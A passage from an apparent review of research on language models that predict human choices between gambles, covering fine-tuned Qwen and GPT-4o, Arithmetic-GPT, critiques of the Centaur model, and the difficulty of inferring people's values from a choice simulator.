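Zhu and colleagues wanted a model that would predict choices and explain its predictions. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on choices13k in three ways, each time using rank-32 adapters, which came to 1.05% of the model's weights. They trained on 13,102 problems and held out 1,462, keeping repeated versions of a problem in the same set.

In one problem, people chose between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The gamble has an expected value of $31.70, and about 71% of people chose it. The model was prompted to act as a psychological theorist and estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option, so the correct answer was 29% for the certain $27 and 71% for the gamble.

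Two of the methods were supervised fine-tuning, one with the standard loss and one with the loss computed only on the human percentages. Both treat percentages as text. If a model processes numbers digit by digit and the human percentage is 71, an answer of 69 gets both digits wrong and an answer of 11 gets one right, although 69 is a far better prediction.

The other method, reinforcement learning, scores the number itself. The model wrote 12 answers to each problem, each with an explanation followed by percentages. An answer's reward was

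1 − |predicted share − actual share|,

with a small bonus for following the format. The training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose there were only three answers to the $27 problem, predicting that 71%, 60% and 40% would gamble. Their rewards would be 1.00, 0.89 and 0.69, with an average of 0.86, so the first two would become more likely and the third less likely. Nobody graded the explanations. They could improve only by leading to better predictions.

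| Training | Squared error on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0694 |
| Supervised, standard loss | 0.0144 |
| Supervised, loss on human answers only | 0.0155 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0148 |

The differences between the three trained versions could be due to chance. Training reduced the typical error from about 26 percentage points to 12, and some of the remaining error is sampling noise in the human data. Before training, the model was probably less accurate than always answering 50%, which would have an error of about 0.05.

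The trained versions still did slightly worse than the best network of Peterson and colleagues, which takes the payoffs and probabilities as numerical inputs and had an error of 0.0113. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different selections of problems, but it provides no evidence that a language model's general knowledge helps it predict choices between ordinary numerical gambles once thousands of training examples are available.

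Reinforcement learning also took much longer to run, at 80 hours on four processors, while each supervised version took about five hours on one older processor. It produced explanations but did not predict choices any better.

### Do the explanations produce the predictions?

A typical explanation gives both expected values, compares them, discusses attitudes to risk and possible biases, and ends with a prediction. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the psychological ideas in these explanations. Expected value appeared 6,495 times and risk aversion 5,210 times, compared with 1,676 for loss aversion, 1,453 for the certainty effect and 470 for probability weighting.

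To test whether the explanations affected the predictions, the researchers removed the final percentages from each explanation and had the other version of the model finish the answer.

| Model making the prediction | Error with its own explanation | Error with the other model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

The untrained model achieved almost 90% of the improvement from training when it was given the trained model's explanations, and the trained model lost all of its improvement when it was given the untrained model's explanations. The predictions therefore depend on the text of the explanation.

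It's less clear that the prediction depends on the psychology in the explanation. The researchers removed the formatted answer at the end, but the text of an explanation could still have included an estimate that about 70% of people would gamble, and then the other model only had to copy the number. A stronger test would remove every such estimate, or change the stated reasons and check whether the prediction changed too.

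The researchers also asked the two supervised versions for explanations, but these didn't help the untrained model at all (errors of 0.0785 and 0.0728). So a model can learn to predict choices accurately without being able to explain them usefully.

Other experiments replaced the human data with artificial choices that followed a known rule. When the choices always favoured the higher expected value, the model's explanations came to focus on expected value but still sometimes mentioned risk aversion, which had no role in the data. In another dataset, the choices depended only on complexity, meaning the number of outcomes each gamble had, and simpler gambles were chosen more often. The model learned to predict these choices to within about three percentage points on average, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the ideas in its explanations.

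In the complexity experiment, the only idea that explained the choices appeared less often than several that explained nothing. How often an idea appears is therefore poor evidence of how much it matters to people's choices, or even to the model's predictions. This is a problem for one of Zhu and colleagues' conclusions, that psychologists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice because expected value and risk aversion are mentioned often.

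Human judges only mildly preferred the trained model's explanations, even though training had cut its squared error by almost four-fifths. Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, compared explanations from before and after training without seeing the final predictions, and picked the trained model's 61.5% of the time. As with simulated behaviour, how reasonable an explanation sounds is a poor guide to how accurate the prediction is.

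Reinforcement learning also needs a capable starting model. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, both supervised methods had an error of about 0.016, while reinforcement learning had an error of 0.053. The small model rarely calculated expected values in its explanations. Zhu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning mostly brings out ideas already present in the model, and say it would probably not have discovered prospect theory if the theory had been absent from the model's earlier training data.

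### Gambles described in words

Language models have a more obvious advantage when the problem contains no numbers. One of Marantz and Plonsky's worded problems was originally a choice between 1 for certain and a gamble that paid 5 with probability 0.23 and otherwise 2. The gamble always pays more, so nobody should take the sure option. The worded version described the sure option as consistent but without surprisingly high rewards, and the gamble as one for "risk-takers", so a reader could sensibly choose either.

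On average, 31 people answered each problem once. Marantz and Plonsky trained their models on 900 problems and tested them on the other 100.

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the worded problems and numerical gambles | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the worded problems | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned with added choices generated by BEAST | 0.0123 |
| Neural network on text embeddings | 0.0138 |
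| Language model choosing for itself, then a regression | 0.0170 |
| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Regression on features based on BEAST | 0.0395 |

Fine-tuned GPT-4o did best, and psychological theory didn't help in any of the three forms tested. The last method's failure is understandable, because it relied on a language model to answer questions such as which option had the better worst case, and the descriptions were written to hide that kind of information. All three methods used the same theory, so another theory might do better.

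The best result, a squared error of 0.0110, is probably close to the lowest achievable. With 31 answers per problem, chance alone adds about 0.008 to the error when people are evenly divided and 0.005 when they split 80 to 20, which is roughly half of the total. The smaller differences in the table may also be due to chance, because there were only 100 test problems.

GPT-4o's advantage over the embedding method came entirely from the 29 problems on which more than 80% of people agreed. On those problems, GPT-4o's error was 0.0066 and the embedding method's was 0.0136. On the other 71, the two methods' errors were practically equal. Fine-tuning seems to have helped GPT-4o predict when a description would put nearly everyone off.

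The order was reversed on numerical gambles. BEAST-GB, which combines BEAST with machine learning, had an error of 0.0092 or 0.0094 (the article gives both figures), compared with 0.0104 for a fine-tuned GPT-4o. The gap could easily be due to chance, because the test used only 104 problems from choices13k and both models predicted the majority's choice 89% of the time. Adding numerical gambles to the training data seemed to improve GPT-4o's predictions for worded gambles, which suggests that people approach the two kinds of problem in partly similar ways.

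### A model trained only on arithmetic

After training on human choices, a language model may fit them well even if it had learned nothing about people beforehand. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested this with Arithmetic-GPT, a model with about 10 million weights that was first trained on a million equations and no sentences. The equations were of the kind needed to calculate expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50.

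Much as Binz and Schulz had done with LLaMA, the researchers then froze the model, gave it the expected-value calculation for each gamble and for the difference between the two, and fitted a regression from its embeddings to the human choices. The table shows how much of the variation in human choices each model explained on held-out problems from choices13k, excluding problems with feedback.

| Source of the embeddings | Variation explained |
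|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT with random weights, before any training | 33.1% |
| Trained on equations without reliable answers | 38.5% |
| Trained on correct equations, all numbers equally common | 56.4% |
| Trained on correct equations, numbers as common as in daily life | 57.7% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, reading the problem as text | 54.0% |
| For comparison: neural network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% |

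An untrained network can be used to explain a third of the variation in human choices, because the regression on its outputs is fitted to those choices. Training the network on arithmetic adds about 25 percentage points, and LLaMA's training on much of the internet adds no more than that. On all of choices13k, including problems with feedback, LLaMA explained slightly more than the arithmetic-trained network (65.6% against 64.3%), though those figures don't come from held-out problems.

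LLaMA's own choice probabilities, without any regression, explained only 14% of the variation. Its embeddings evidently contain the information needed to predict people's choices, but the model doesn't use that information to predict them until it is fitted to human data. The same is probably true of the original LLaMA, which did no better than guessing until Binz and Schulz added their linear layer.

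The article's main comparison overstates Arithmetic-GPT's advantage over prospect theory. It reports that Arithmetic-GPT explains 70.8% of the variation and prospect theory 51.5%, but both figures come from the problems used for fitting. The regression can overfit much more than prospect theory because it has 960 inputs, while prospect theory has only a few parameters. On held-out problems, Arithmetic-GPT explains 57.7%, which suggests a much smaller lead.

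Zhu and colleagues emphasize the distribution of numbers in the equations. Small amounts of money and probabilities near 0 and 1 are especially common in everyday language and bank records. When Arithmetic-GPT learned from equations with this distribution, its embeddings of probabilities and amounts resembled the curves of prospect theory, with a γ of 0.58 and a λ of 1.4. The researchers suggest that human biases might likewise come from errors in calculating expected values.

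The table offers little support for that possibility. When all numbers were equally common, the curves looked less human, but the model explained only 1.3 points less of the variation, so the human-looking curves can't be the reason it predicts well. They are also a reason to interpret λ, the loss-aversion parameter, with caution, because they make a program that has never made a choice or lost anything appear loss averse.

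### From online workers to students

All of these tests on choices13k hold out problems but not people, and the participants in the training and test data come from the same online marketplace. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) checked whether models trained on choices13k also predict the choices of a different group in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*.

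Their other main dataset, CPC15, covers 150 problems and 446 students in laboratories at two Israeli universities, the Technion and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes a later extension that brought the total to 270 problems and 926 people, again mostly undergraduates from the same two universities.

CPC15 is too small to train a neural network from scratch. Thomas and colleagues therefore used an idea from Bourgin and colleagues, who trained networks first on many artificial choices generated by BEAST, a psychological theory, and then on human choices. The table gives squared errors on test problems.

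| Network trained on | Error on CPC15 | Error on choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST's choices, then CPC15 | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| choices13k | 0.0194 | 0.0130 |
| BEAST's choices, then choices13k | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |

The figures are best compared within a column, because choices13k has fewer people per problem, which adds sampling noise to any model's error. On the students' choices, the network trained on choices13k had almost four times the error of the one trained on students, despite training on far more problems. Training first on BEAST's choices reduced the error, but BEAST's parameters had been fitted to CPC15, so that network had indirectly learned something about the students.

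The two groups differed most on problems where one option dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as high a chance of reaching every amount and a higher chance of reaching some. On most such problems, the dominating option received 84% to 100% of choices in CPC15 and 62% to 97% in choices13k. No reasonable taste for risk explains choosing the dominated option, so many of these choices were probably mistakes or guesses.

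Thomas and colleagues then tried to turn predictions for students into predictions for online workers by adding noise. In their best-fitting model, 27.6% of the online workers guess at random. The rest choose as the students do but less consistently, with their log-odds multiplied by 0.62. Scaling the log-odds this way is the same as reducing η in the choice rule from the coin-flip example.

With the 1992 parameters and an η of 1, the model predicts that 19% of students would accept the $6/$4 flip. For the online participants, lower consistency raises this to about 29%, and adding the guessers raises it to about 35%. A researcher looking only at the online data might conclude that the online participants were less loss averse than the students, even though the model gives both groups the same preferences and only makes the online group's choices noisier.

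Adding this noise reduced the student-trained network's error on choices13k from 0.0277 to 0.0153, not far above the 0.0130 of the network trained on choices13k. Thomas and colleagues used choices13k to estimate the noise, but the noise has only two parameters, which is very few to close most of the gap between the networks.

The noise model doesn't establish that a quarter of the workers were guessing. The choices13k dataset contains only average choices, so nobody can identify individual guessers. The groups also differed in more than attention, since the students came to a laboratory in Israel and earned about 45 shekels on average, far more than the American online workers. Laboratory data aren't necessarily better, either. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check.

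Whatever the cause, a model trained on choices13k learns that a noticeable share of people choose plainly worse options, and it will predict the same for students, investors or patients. More data from the same marketplace wouldn't correct this. The problems also involve only two options and small amounts of money, so a good score on held-out problems can't show how well the model would predict which mortgage people choose.

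Training on a wider range of behaviour might help, but the gains on new tasks can be modest. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares eight language models before and after fine-tuning on human behaviour, on experiments that weren't in the training data. On a loss-aversion task, seven of the eight improved. The largest, with 14 billion weights, had its negative log-likelihood fall from 0.53 to 0.50. Guessing scores 0.69, so the model already had most of its advantage over guessing before fine-tuning.

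## Tests of what Centaur has learned

Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, that its developers fine-tuned on Psych-101, the set of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. On average, it predicted held-out participants' choices better than cognitive models, which are programs that psychologists build to describe how people do one particular task. Critics dispute whether it does this by using the information in the task much as a participant does, or by relying on regularities in the records that predict the next answer whatever the task is. Such regularities would be enough for a good score on familiar experiments but would help little in predicting choices between gambles that nobody has tried yet.

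### Replacing the instructions

Psych-101 presents each participant's session as one long text. The instructions come first, followed by a record of every trial, with the participant's choices in double angle brackets. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered these texts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions and kept the record of the trials.
- They removed everything except the choices.
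- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J after every opening bracket, whatever the rest of the text said.

The Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* simplified the last of these, giving the new instruction as "Please choose option A".

Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that understands its instructions should do no better than chance when they are removed, and should always answer J when told to. Centaur did neither. With the instructions missing or misleading, it predicted participants' choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks tested, and better than Llama without fine-tuning on two. When it saw only the choices, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks. However, it did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version.

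Three of the four tasks involved uncertain payoffs that participants had to learn from feedback. In the garden task, for instance, they accepted or rejected trees and learned from the points they earned which kinds grew best in each of two gardens. The fourth task was to judge a quantity from several cues. None of the four was a choice between gambles with stated odds.

The cognitive models were also fairly weak baselines. On the garden task, the cognitive model's negative log-likelihood is 0.91, which is worse than guessing (0.69). On another of the four tasks, it is only slightly better than guessing (1.04 against 1.10). These models use one set of parameters for all new participants, while Centaur can adjust to each person based on their earlier choices.

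It's also doubtful that Centaur should have followed the instruction to answer J. As *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) points out, Centaur predicts what a participant will do next from a record of the experiment, rather than taking part itself. If the record shows the participant pressing I on trial after trial, she is ignoring the instruction, and the best prediction is that she will continue to do so. A cleaner test would look only at the first trial, before the record contradicts the instruction.

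The version without instructions has a similar weakness. The garden record includes what participants would have earned "had you accepted to plant the tree", so a reader could work out most of the task from it. Liu and Ding added the misleading order for this reason. Their strongest evidence is the version with only the choices, because a reader could not work out the task from those.

Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took no part in building Centaur or in Liu and Ding's tests, told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the broader programme but do "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's developers did not answer the outlet's questions about the criticism. Their original results already provide part of a reply, because Centaur also predicted choices in experiments outside its training data. Liu and Ding did not address this finding.

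### What earlier choices reveal

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between a participant's successive choices. For example, a participant who has pressed the same key ten times in a row will probably press it again, and a program can predict this without knowing what the key does. In their tests, Centaur beat cognitive models even when the prompt contained no psychological task, but it underperformed on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

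A model can reasonably use a person's earlier choices to predict later ones. If a woman has refused a coin flip that wins $6 or loses $3, anyone would expect her to refuse one that wins $6 or loses $4, because her first refusal reveals something about her attitude to losses. A program that simply predicts that people will repeat their earlier choices would also predict a refusal. But if the next flip wins $6 or loses 50 cents, someone who understands the gambles would expect her to accept, while the program would still predict a refusal.

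The table shows Centaur's results on gambles as negative log-likelihoods (lower is better). They come from *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, in which Oh and Gobet ran Centaur again. CPC18 is the extended version of the Israeli student data.

| Experiment | Guessing | Cognitive model | Llama-3.1-70B | Centaur, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choices13k | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
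| CPC18 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Decisions from description | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Centaur's score of 0.43 on choices13k (lower is better) is too good to come from the gambles alone. A program that predicted every choice share exactly would score no better than about 0.56, the same limit that made CENTaUR's total puzzling. However, participants answered each problem five times, and Centaur's input includes their earlier answers.

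Suppose that people repeat their previous answer 87% of the time. A program that relied only on this for the last four answers would score about 0.39 on them. If it also predicted the first answer as well as the gambles allow (about 0.59), its average would be 0.43, the same as Centaur's. If it guessed the first answer instead, its average would be 0.45. The 87% is invented, but the example shows that such a score may depend very little on knowing anything about gambles.

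On decisions from description, Centaur's lead over the cognitive model is only 0.02 in the re-run, or 0.08 with the score that its developers published. Participants in these experiments usually answer each problem once, which would leave Centaur fewer answers to repeat. The small lead therefore fits the shortcut objection, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

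The best reply to the objection comes from Oh and Gobet, who fine-tuned smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed different parts of the prompt. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − score with the altered text) / (ln k − score with the full text),

where k is the number of options, so that ln k is the score for guessing. For example, if a model scores 0.43 on a two-option task with the full text and 0.50 without the instructions, R is 0.19/0.26, or about 73%. The table shows averages for eight models on 27 experiments.

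| Text that the model reads | Advantage retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with placeholders such as "some points" for what participants saw and earned | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and the earlier choices | −26% |

Removing the instructions reduced the advantage only slightly, in agreement with Liu and Ding. Hiding what participants saw and earned eliminated it. Oh and Gobet conclude that earlier choices alone can't explain the models' accuracy, and that Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two sequential tasks they examined but not on average.

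The earlier choices may contain more information than the negative values suggest. A model with no useful information would score zero if its predictions reflected that uncertainty. A negative score requires confident mistakes, and one likely cause is that the models were never trained on text full of placeholders. Fine-tuning a model on the choices alone would be a fairer test. Oh and Gobet also ran the original test only on their own models, so it is indirect evidence about Centaur.

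Researchers also shuffled the earlier trials. In an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the order of the trials carries no information, and shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In an experiment where people choose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, each offer depends on the participant's last answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that continued the same pattern of key presses in every task would probably not have shown this difference.

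### Predicting one choice and generating many

A researcher who replaces participants with Centaur has no human choices to put in the prompt, so the model has to base each new choice on its own earlier ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model that predicts human choices well may still fail to simulate participants this way.

Suppose a person plays two slot machines 100 times, and the better machine becomes the worse one after play 50. She notices and switches once, on play 56. A program that always gives a 95% probability to the previous choice has an excellent negative log-likelihood on her choices, about 0.08 per choice. But when the program generates its own choices, it switches about five times, at random moments, regardless of what the machines pay.

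Namazova and colleagues had Centaur both predict and generate choices on a similar task. It predicted choices better than Llama-3.1-70B, but when it generated its own, its response to the reversal was weaker and varied widely. In some runs it chose the same machine to the end. Llama's behaviour was closer to the target pattern, but that pattern came from a simple learning program, not human participants, so the comparison tests human likeness only indirectly.

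Two other tests used human data. On the horizon task, where people explore more when they have more choices left, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own choices didn't show the human pattern. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to discover an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made far more errors than people, both by keeping to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

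*Centaur* had reached a more favourable conclusion, reporting that the model produced "meaningful open-loop behavior" when it generated its own choices on the horizon task and another learning task. Resolving the two studies' disagreement about the horizon task would take a run with the same prompts, payoffs and measures.

The distinction between predicting a person's answer and generating one matters less for a single gamble with stated odds, because there are no earlier choices and both start from the same probability. But in long sessions Centaur can read dozens of real answers, so its scores there may greatly overstate how well it would simulate people who have not yet answered anything.

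### How much the 70 billion weights contribute

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion weights, on Psych-101. On the 38 experiments for which Centaur's developers published a cognitive model, the re-run of Centaur scored 0.524 on average. With adapters of the same rank as the ones Centaur's developers had used to fine-tune it, two models with 8 billion weights scored 0.517, one with 4 billion scored 0.520 and one with 3 billion scored 0.523. With adapters of rank 32, a model with only 0.6 billion weights matched Centaur. However, the small models had one advantage, because Centaur's developers had stored its original weights at lower precision.

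The table shows several models' scores on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect prediction is 100. The small models here have rank-16 adapters. The last column covers the two new experiments on risky decisions, one on loss aversion and one comparing described options with options people know from experience.

| Model | 34 experiments from Psych-101 | 15 new experiments | Two new risky-choice experiments |
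|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, re-run | 46 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 48 | 45 | 37 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 46 | 33 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 45 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B, not fine-tuned | 34 | 37 | 29 |

Model size makes little difference on familiar experiments. Fine-tuning improved the eight main models' negative log-likelihood by 0.188 on average, while increasing model size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights improved it by only 0.019. On choices13k, all eight scored 0.43 or 0.44, about the same as Centaur. The fit evidently comes from training on records of the same tasks and doesn't require any extra knowledge a 70-billion-weight model has.

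On new experiments, however, larger models did better, and Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning beat the fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion weights. General ability therefore seems to help with unfamiliar tasks, although Centaur's additional size brought almost no improvement over 14 billion weights. Centaur scored slightly lower on the two risky-choice experiments, but two experiments are too few to be good evidence that it is worse at them.

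More data of the same kind probably wouldn't change much. For the 14-billion-weight model, each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before, and the last doubling improved the score by only 0.008. Training on other human data is no substitute. Be.FM, a model fine-tuned on economic games, personality surveys and behavioural science papers, did about as badly on Psych-101 as ordinary models without that training.

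These results don't settle the shortcut dispute. A small model could match a large one because both have learned to expect repetition, or because the experiments are simple enough for a small model to use properly. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models may be close to the limit set by randomness in people's answers. They also accept that the limit could come from the training method.

### Prediction and explanation

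Even a perfect predictor might tell us little about the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object to presenting Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, meaning one account of how memory, learning, decisions and other mental processes work together. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and to describe them in cognitive terms.
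2. Centaur proposes none. It estimates the next token from the preceding text.
3. Therefore Centaur, as it stands, can't lead to a theory of cognition, however well it predicts behaviour.

They add that a real theory rules out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur's training method could fit such data as readily as real data. A good fit to human behaviour is therefore weaker evidence for Centaur than for a theory that could fit only human behaviour.

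Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, attack the inference from behaviour to mechanism, which they call the "ascription fallacy":

1. Centaur's developers trained it to reproduce human responses, so a close match is what one would expect.
2. Very different mechanisms can produce the same responses to the same inputs.
3. A close match therefore doesn't show that Centaur works as people do.

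To support their argument, Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models background information about a learning task instead of training them on it. The models came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the models are equally good, but the results show that a model can get a similar fit without training on human choices. They apply the same reasoning to a finding by Centaur's developers, that the model's internal activity became more similar to human brain activity after fine-tuning. The similarity may arise because the model and the people were doing the same task.

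The dispute depends mainly on whether a theory must describe mechanisms. If it must, Centaur isn't a theory, and its developers could reply only that it is a tool for finding one, which is how they have used it. In an experiment where people chose between options with positive and negative ratings, they used DeepSeek-R1 to generate an explanation of the choices, which they turned into a formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula did not, and used these to design a new formula that people can interpret and that predicts as well as Centaur. This method works even if Centaur itself explains nothing. Oh and Gobet recommend their smaller models for the same purpose.

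Orr and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that Centaur is general at all. They propose that a model is general only if it does well on tasks with different structures, and they count the procedure the model follows as part of the task. Centaur always reads text and returns a token, so all 160 experiments are one task for it under this definition. But the definition also means that no next-token predictor could count as general, whatever it could predict. Orr and colleagues see no contradiction in praising Centaur's predictions while denying that it is general.

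Someone who only wants to know how many people will refuse the $6/$4 flip doesn't need Centaur to resemble a brain. She does need its predictions to hold when the gambles change, so some objections about its mechanism still matter to her. According to Science (2025), critics found that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that it behaves implausibly under simple manipulations because it lacks basic human limits. A simulator without human limits on memory and calculation may predict choices poorly when a gamble has ten outcomes instead of two.

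Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur is given a written version of each experiment, and nobody has tested whether people respond to those versions as they did to the originals. This gap is serious for tasks that depend on split-second reactions to pictures, but less worrying for gambles, because a gamble with stated odds is already a short piece of text.

### What a fair test on new gambles would require

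Tests of Centaur need new gambles, not just new participants, because its training data, Psych-101, may contain other people's answers to the same problems. Researchers should record the model's predictions before anyone answers. Psych-101 includes choices13k and CPC18, so the tests should also include some types of gambles that those datasets lack, such as gambles with large stakes or more than two options. Testing for loss aversion requires coin flips that combine a gain with a loss.

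A test should give participants the same text as the model and separately score the model's predictions of their first answer to each problem, with none of the person's choices in the prompt. A further score could show how much the predictions improve when the prompt includes the person's answers to other gambles. Every competing model should have access to those answers too, so prospect theory should be fitted to each person separately. The other competitors should include a program that predicts people will repeat their earlier choices, a small fine-tuned model, and Llama without fine-tuning.

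Researchers could test what Centaur infers from a person's earlier answers by editing those answers. They might have the person refuse several coin flips, then offer her flips that win $6 or lose $4, $2 or 50 cents, with the answer keys swapped in half the prompts. If Centaur has inferred something about her attitude to losses, its probability of acceptance should rise as the possible loss shrinks, and should depend on the gamble rather than on which key means "accept". Researchers would also need to offer the same choices to people who really refused the earlier flips, to learn how steep the rise should be.

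The sample also has to be large enough to tell good models apart. If 200 people answer each problem once, chance adds at most 0.00125 to the squared error of the predicted shares. With 15 people it can add about 0.017, which is more than the error of the best models on choices13k. Some of the 200 should come from outside the online marketplace that supplied choices13k, so that a model can't do well just by predicting how often that marketplace's workers guess.

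## Inferring what people value from a simulator of their choices

Suppose that a successor to Centaur passed all these tests and predicted every choice that any person would make. Developers who want a system to act on people's behalf might then try to read people's values from it. The reasoning is short:

1. The simulator predicts every choice a person would make.
2. A person's choices reveal what she prefers.
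3. So anyone with the simulator can work out her preferences.

Premise 1 is far from true of present models. Even if it were true, the argument would not establish its conclusion, because premise 2 is only roughly true. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that someone who fails to achieve a goal within her reach didn't necessarily want to fail. Her choices depend on both what she values and how well she pursues it, and the simulator outputs only the resulting choices.

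### The easy goal inference problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) asks how to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of everything she would do after any sequence of observations. He calls this the easy version because real developers have neither, but he still considers it wide open. Interviewing her wouldn't help, since the table already contains her answers to every question.

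A perfectly accurate model of a person's choices only imitates her, mistakes included. A system meant to decide better than she does must copy some of her choices and drop others, so it needs a model of her errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Developers can't get that model by the usual method of keeping whichever version predicts best, because accurate prediction doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

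Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people are nearly rational and their errors are simple. When someone drives from one place to another, an observer can safely assume that she wants to arrive. He doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Many values fit the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour π lists what she does in every situation, and a pair (p, R) fits it if p(R) = π.

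Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π meets the requirement. Observing more behaviour can't narrow down the reward function, since π already covers every situation. Building on work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever a system does for a person whose planner is unknown, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

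For example, suppose a woman accepts an even bet only if the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss. She refuses the coin flip that would win her $6 or lose her $4. The table gives three explanations for her refusal.

| What she values | How she chooses | Value of the flip to her |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a dollar is as bad as winning one is good | Counts losses double by mistake, then picks the higher average | +1 |
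| Losing a dollar is twice as bad as winning one is good | Picks the higher average correctly | −1 |
| Losing a dollar is twice as good as winning one is bad | Picks the lower average by mistake | +1 |

All three explanations predict the same answer to every even bet, so offering her more of these bets can't tell them apart. But they lead to different advice. A good adviser would accept the flip for her if the first explanation were true and refuse it if the second were. If the third were true, she would want to lose, so he would accept the flip and then look for a worse bet, such as one that wins $1 or loses $10.

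The loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2 in every row. Even a researcher who measured λ perfectly, without the problems that affected the fits by Ge and colleagues, wouldn't know whether it came from a mistake or from what people value.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The third explanation looks contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether a preference for simplicity would identify the right pair of planner and reward function. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

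Simplicity doesn't pick out the right combination of values and decision rule, partly because reversing every value and replacing "pick the higher" with "pick the lower" hardly changes the length of the program. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish a person from someone with the opposite values who always chooses badly.

The other reason is that some useless explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. Any program that explains her behaviour must contain enough information to produce π, and these contain little else. In one, she values nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, she values, at every moment, exactly what she is about to do, so she never makes a mistake. A developer adopts this second explanation by using a choice simulator directly as a preference model, since each option then scores highly just because the person would choose it.

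These results assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation can be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is much longer than the useless ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and because people disagree about what counts as a bias. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of reversed values remains.

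People can infer what others want, and they often agree in their inferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. GPT-4o's inferences about candy preferences closely matched people's, which suggests that language models have learned some of these assumptions from text, though it doesn't show that the assumptions are correct.

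We can rule out the woman who wants to lose by assuming that people usually pursue what they want, an assumption few would dispute. Choosing between the first two women is harder, because thoughtful people disagree about which of them resembles the rest of us.

Evidence about how a person reaches her decision might help show what she values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Someone who could inspect her decision process would know which explanation was right, provided they knew what the parts of that process represented.

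A choice simulator can't supply this evidence, since its internal workings don't have to resemble the person's. Even if researchers found something like λ inside Centaur, they wouldn't learn whether λ reflects a value or a mistake in people.

### The case for correcting choices

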